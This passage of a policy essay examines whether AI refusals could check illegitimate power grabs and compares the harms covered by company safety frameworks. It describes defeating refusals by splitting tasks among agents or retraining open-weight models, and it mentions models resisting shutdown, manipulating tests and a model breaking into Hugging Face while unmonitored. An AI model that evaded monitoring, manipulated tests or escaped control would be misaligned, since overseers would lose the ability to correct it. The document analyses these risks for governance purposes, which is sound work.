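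However, developers could train models to refuse, rather than to be the obedient workforce that worries some philosophers. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used in training Claude, says that power grabs have historically needed the help of many people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". It asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution forbids a few things outright, including helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

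AI refusal could in some ways work better than human conscience. Soldiers who refuse orders risk prison or worse, and each has to guess whether the others will refuse too. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together. If AI did most of a government's work and all of it refused, a would-be dictator might have no one left to carry out his orders.

The same uniformity is a weakness, because a trick that worked on one copy would work on all of them. A plotter could also divide the work among agents. In the experiments, agents given one piece of a task overlooked who might get hurt. For example, an agent assigned only to book buses for a thousand soldiers might never learn where they were going.

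### Who decides what is illegitimate

An order to drag elected lawmakers out of a parliament to stop a vote is easy to judge, because it is illegitimate almost anywhere. Martial law can be harder, because South Korea's constitution lets a president declare it in an emergency, and the court took four months to rule that this declaration was unlawful. A model asked to draft the decree that evening would have had to comply or refuse within seconds, perhaps after its user had told it that armed rebels were in the building.

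Anthropic's constitution has Claude ask whether the people involved gained power by a fair process, such as an election, or by fraud and coercion. It also has Claude ask whether courts, elections or a free press still constrain them, and whether they are acting openly. It says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. That covers a leader who changes the law to remove them, which is how many elected leaders have dismantled democracies. This position is also hard to reconcile with a contract that permits any lawful use.

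Hegseth's complaint that unelected technology executives wanted a veto over the military is stronger here than it was in the contract dispute. A company that trains a model to judge legitimacy is writing rules for a government that voters chose. The model could obey illegitimate orders or refuse valid ones, and refusing valid orders during an invasion might lead to deaths. The company might also want power for itself.

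A narrow rule can meet part of this objection. Many armies already require soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders, without giving them a veto over strategy. A developer could hold a model to the same standard, publish that standard, and let outsiders test whether the model follows it and whether anyone has trained it to have a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to set such rules too. They recommend that militaries buy AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The Pentagon now buys from several providers, for reasons unrelated to coups.

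### What stops a state from training its own

The constitution applies to the Claude models that Anthropic offers to the public, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government version would matter most in a coup. Claude is also supposed to refuse openly and never to sabotage its overseers or resist retraining. That limit makes sense while nobody can be sure a model's values are sound, but it means whoever controls the training can remove the refusal.

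A state doesn't need the best model either. It could download an open-weight model a few months behind the leading ones and undo its refusals with a modest amount of further training. A government that already controls its country's developers wouldn't have to do that.

Replacing the model secretly is harder, because someone has to retrain it, install the new version and explain why the old one had to go. If each person who knows the plan independently has a 5% chance of warning somebody, a warning is practically certain with 1,000 soldiers but only 40% likely with ten engineers. Training models to refuse would therefore move the decision from many soldiers to a few engineers. That is a weaker check than the soldiers provided, but much better than none. Retraining also takes time, which a leader who acts on impulse may not have.

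The safeguard is thus likely to work best in a democracy whose military depends on models that others built, and against a plot that begins suddenly. It offers little protection to people whose government has planned for years. A legislature that wanted this protection would have to require it in advance, by writing the refusal into the military's AI contracts and making unauthorised retraining a crime. The "any lawful use" clause would not conflict with such a law, because overthrowing the constitution is not lawful.

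## What company safety frameworks cover and leave out

Claude's constitution contains Anthropic's rule against helping with a coup, but the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no capability threshold for coups. The difference matters because companies make their firmest public promises in their safety frameworks, where reaching a threshold is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Each policy covers a short list of harms, and OpenAI has published the criteria it used to choose which harms to cover.

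### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI studies five others without setting thresholds, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

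OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if it can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm. This test excludes very few known risks, since people have described how AI could lead to pandemics, market crashes and mass unemployment, but it does exclude dangers that nobody has thought of yet. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI used to treat these "unknown unknowns" as a separate category and now plans only to revise the framework once they become known.

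A risk is measurable if OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track it. Hacking easily meets this standard because testers can give a model a network to break into. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the list of capabilities it only studies, partly because fully studying their development requires access to classified information. Harms that depend on how many people use a model are also hard to test for in advance. For example, a developer can check whether a model writes good product descriptions, but not whether firms will stop hiring writers.

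OpenAI counts a risk as severe only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A sexual deepfake can ruin someone's life without coming near that threshold. If AI-written phishing cost a million people $1,000 each, the $1 billion total would still be far below it. Job loss might qualify. If AI cut the pay of 40 million workers by $5,000 a year, they would lose $200 billion a year, though OpenAI might not count this as damage, because employers and customers would gain much of what the workers lost.

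The "net new" criterion compares an outcome with what was possible using the tools of about 2021, so it excludes propaganda that a state with thousands of paid writers could already produce. But an outcome also counts as new if AI lets a different kind of attacker cause it, or makes it possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Since AI makes so many things cheaper, the criterion probably excludes less than it seems to.

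The last criterion excludes the most harms. People must feel the harm immediately, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The release of a dangerous pathogen qualifies. Job loss usually doesn't, because it builds up over years and a government can support the people affected. Competition authorities can also regulate a monopoly, and a town council swamped with letters can change how it collects comments.

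A slow harm can still meet OpenAI's criterion if nobody can undo it. Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose the means of correcting their institutions. If they are right, this harm is irremediable, and the main obstacle to tracking it is that nobody knows how to measure it by testing a model. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a remedy must be politically feasible as well as technically possible. For example, income support could help displaced workers, but only if a legislature voted for it.

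OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed systemic or societal solutions. According to the LessWrong commentary, this means OpenAI considers the harm "mundane and reversible", but the harm is unlikely to stay that way as models become more persuasive.

None of the five criteria is about whether a safeguard could reduce the harm. The harms that meet the criteria still overlap with those that safeguards can reduce, because sudden, severe harms usually involve an attacker or a misbehaving model. But OpenAI's framework leaves out sexual deepfakes because they aren't severe enough, even though a developer can make its model refuse to generate them with little loss to other users.

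### Revisions and legal requirements

OpenAI has been revising its safety framework since the summer. Constantin (2026) reported the plan on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI still used the existing threshold to classify Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. On 28 September, it said it was working on a framework for its new training practices. The changes it had described by then concerned how to monitor, align and contain models, not which harms to track.

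Legal requirements have done more to widen the list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also covers much less severe harm, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Millions of small losses that add up to a large harm would still fall outside that part of the definition.

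The legal requirement has made OpenAI put manipulation back on its list, but OpenAI has not yet defined levels of risk for it, so there is no threshold that could stop a release. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

### How the lists compare

The European Union's code of practice lists the same four risks, as does METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based on a draft of the code. Google DeepMind's list is similar. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier, so whether a harm belongs in a safety framework is partly a matter of judgement.

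In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower capability levels to its safety framework to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but finds that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability. The 2025 version of Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

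| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Studied, no thresholds | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, without levels | Yes | Under loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes | No separate threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
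| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 version | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate category |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which is surprising because its models can carry out long simulated attacks. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends showing that they don't make any user significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would cover catastrophic cyberattacks. But models may be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks well before they can automate AI research.

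None of these policies has a threshold for job loss or market concentration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers more than the companies' lists do, with chapters on labour markets and on risks to human autonomy.

### Anthropic and the balance of power

Anthropic's framework comes closest to covering rivalry between states. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples of these fields, but for now it tests only AI research.

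A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times what they cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, they would have to multiply it by 81 in a year to meet this condition.

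Anthropic promises that at that point it will have completed ambitious security research projects, and that it will log and analyse all critical AI development work, assess its models' behaviour and have at least one outside expert review its risk report. It recommends that companies across the industry show that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

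These measures would help if a foreign government tried to steal a model or an executive tried to use one to seize power, but they would do little about a government that bought the model legally. Suppose a company automated weapons research and sold the system to its own country's military. The balance of power could shift quickly even if nobody stole the model and it did exactly what its users asked. Strong security might make the shift larger by stopping rival states from copying the model, though it would also prevent a theft that could speed up an arms race.

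Anthropic also recommends that independent bodies assess developers' safety arguments and that countries harmonise their rules. Harmonised rules could stop countries from weakening safety standards to compete, but they wouldn't limit how large a military advantage one country could gain. So although Anthropic's threshold refers to a structural risk, the measures attached to it mostly address theft, misuse and misalignment.

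### How specific the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

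Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so the lists of risks in their frameworks probably won't grow much unless outsiders push for it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies say only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision.

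The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so other researchers might have chosen or weighted them differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since updated their policies. The comparison between companies is more persuasive than the low totals because it shows that many of the missing commitments are practical enough for at least one competitor to have made them.

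### The case for a narrow policy

Companies say they leave some harms out of their frameworks on purpose. "The purpose of the framework is to focus on catastrophic risks," the OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Anthropic also wants to keep its framework focused on its most important measures against catastrophe, and says its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns.

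The companies deal with many of the excluded harms in other ways. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed deepfakes, young people's safety and help for workers among its priorities.

There is a good argument for a narrow policy. A company can test a model's hacking ability and delay its release if that ability reaches a certain level, as OpenAI did with Astra. An equivalent rule for unemployment is hard to write. The company would have to decide how many lost jobs were too many and estimate how many its own model had caused, and it could only make that estimate after releasing the model.

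But a narrow policy is enforceable only if its promises are specific, and the scoring study found that many are not. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines could lead companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

The other policies also vary in what they can do. A usage rule can forbid sexual deepfakes, and the developer can train its model to refuse to make them. Usage rules don't help the displaced writer, because the firm that replaced her didn't break any. Research and lobbying might help her, but neither commits the company to a result. A company could still make promises about job loss that outsiders could check, such as a promise to publish quarterly figures on which kinds of work its customers automate. Those figures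 would give governments earlier warning than employment statistics do.

### Seven harms compared

The next table applies the five questions to seven harms. Each answer is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and several could change as models improve.

| Harm | Remains if every model behaves as intended? | Can a model refuse and still serve everyone else? | Same help elsewhere? | Works if one developer adopts it? | Controller wants to prevent it? | Main limit | In company frameworks? |
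|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons made by novices | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Coordination | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Partly | Often, after some months | Briefly | Usually | Coordination and dual use | Mostly |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Usually | Coordination | No |
| Loss of control over a model | No | Yes | Not relevant | For its own models | Yes, but competition interferes | Weak techniques and coordination | Yes, in little detail |
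| Job loss | Yes | No | Yes | No | Rarely | In principle | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | No | Not relevant | No | Rarely | In principle | No |
| Military rivalry | Yes | No | Yes | No | Rarely | In principle and conflict of interest | Barely |

Whether attackers could substitute another model for a safeguarded one is least certain for biological weapons, because public comparisons of open-weight and closed models don't cover that use. For cyberattacks, the answer depends on how well defended the target is. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns well-defended systems, where safeguards on leading models can reduce harm the most because attackers may still need those models.

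The answer about whether models can refuse to make sexual deepfakes assumes that they can refuse all nude images without much loss to legitimate users. Open models already make such images, though, so safeguards could have reduced this harm much more if developers had added them before releasing those models.

Loss of control is the most disputed harm in the table. A perfect safeguard would prevent it almost by definition, because a model that behaves exactly as its developer intends doesn't escape or resist shutdown, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research questions instead of plans for this risk. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

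A developer also has to apply the safeguards it has. Constantin reported that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the company's monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models have access to tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A company that skipped the monitoring could train more cheaply than its rivals, so the coordination problem is more serious here than for a classifier that adds 1%. Developers that did monitor their models would also still be exposed to harm from that company's model.

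People could also lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, even if every model does what its owner wants. Safeguards on models can't prevent this kind of loss of control, and company frameworks don't cover it. OpenAI, for example, defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition would not include a society that could still switch off its AI systems but could no longer feed itself without them.
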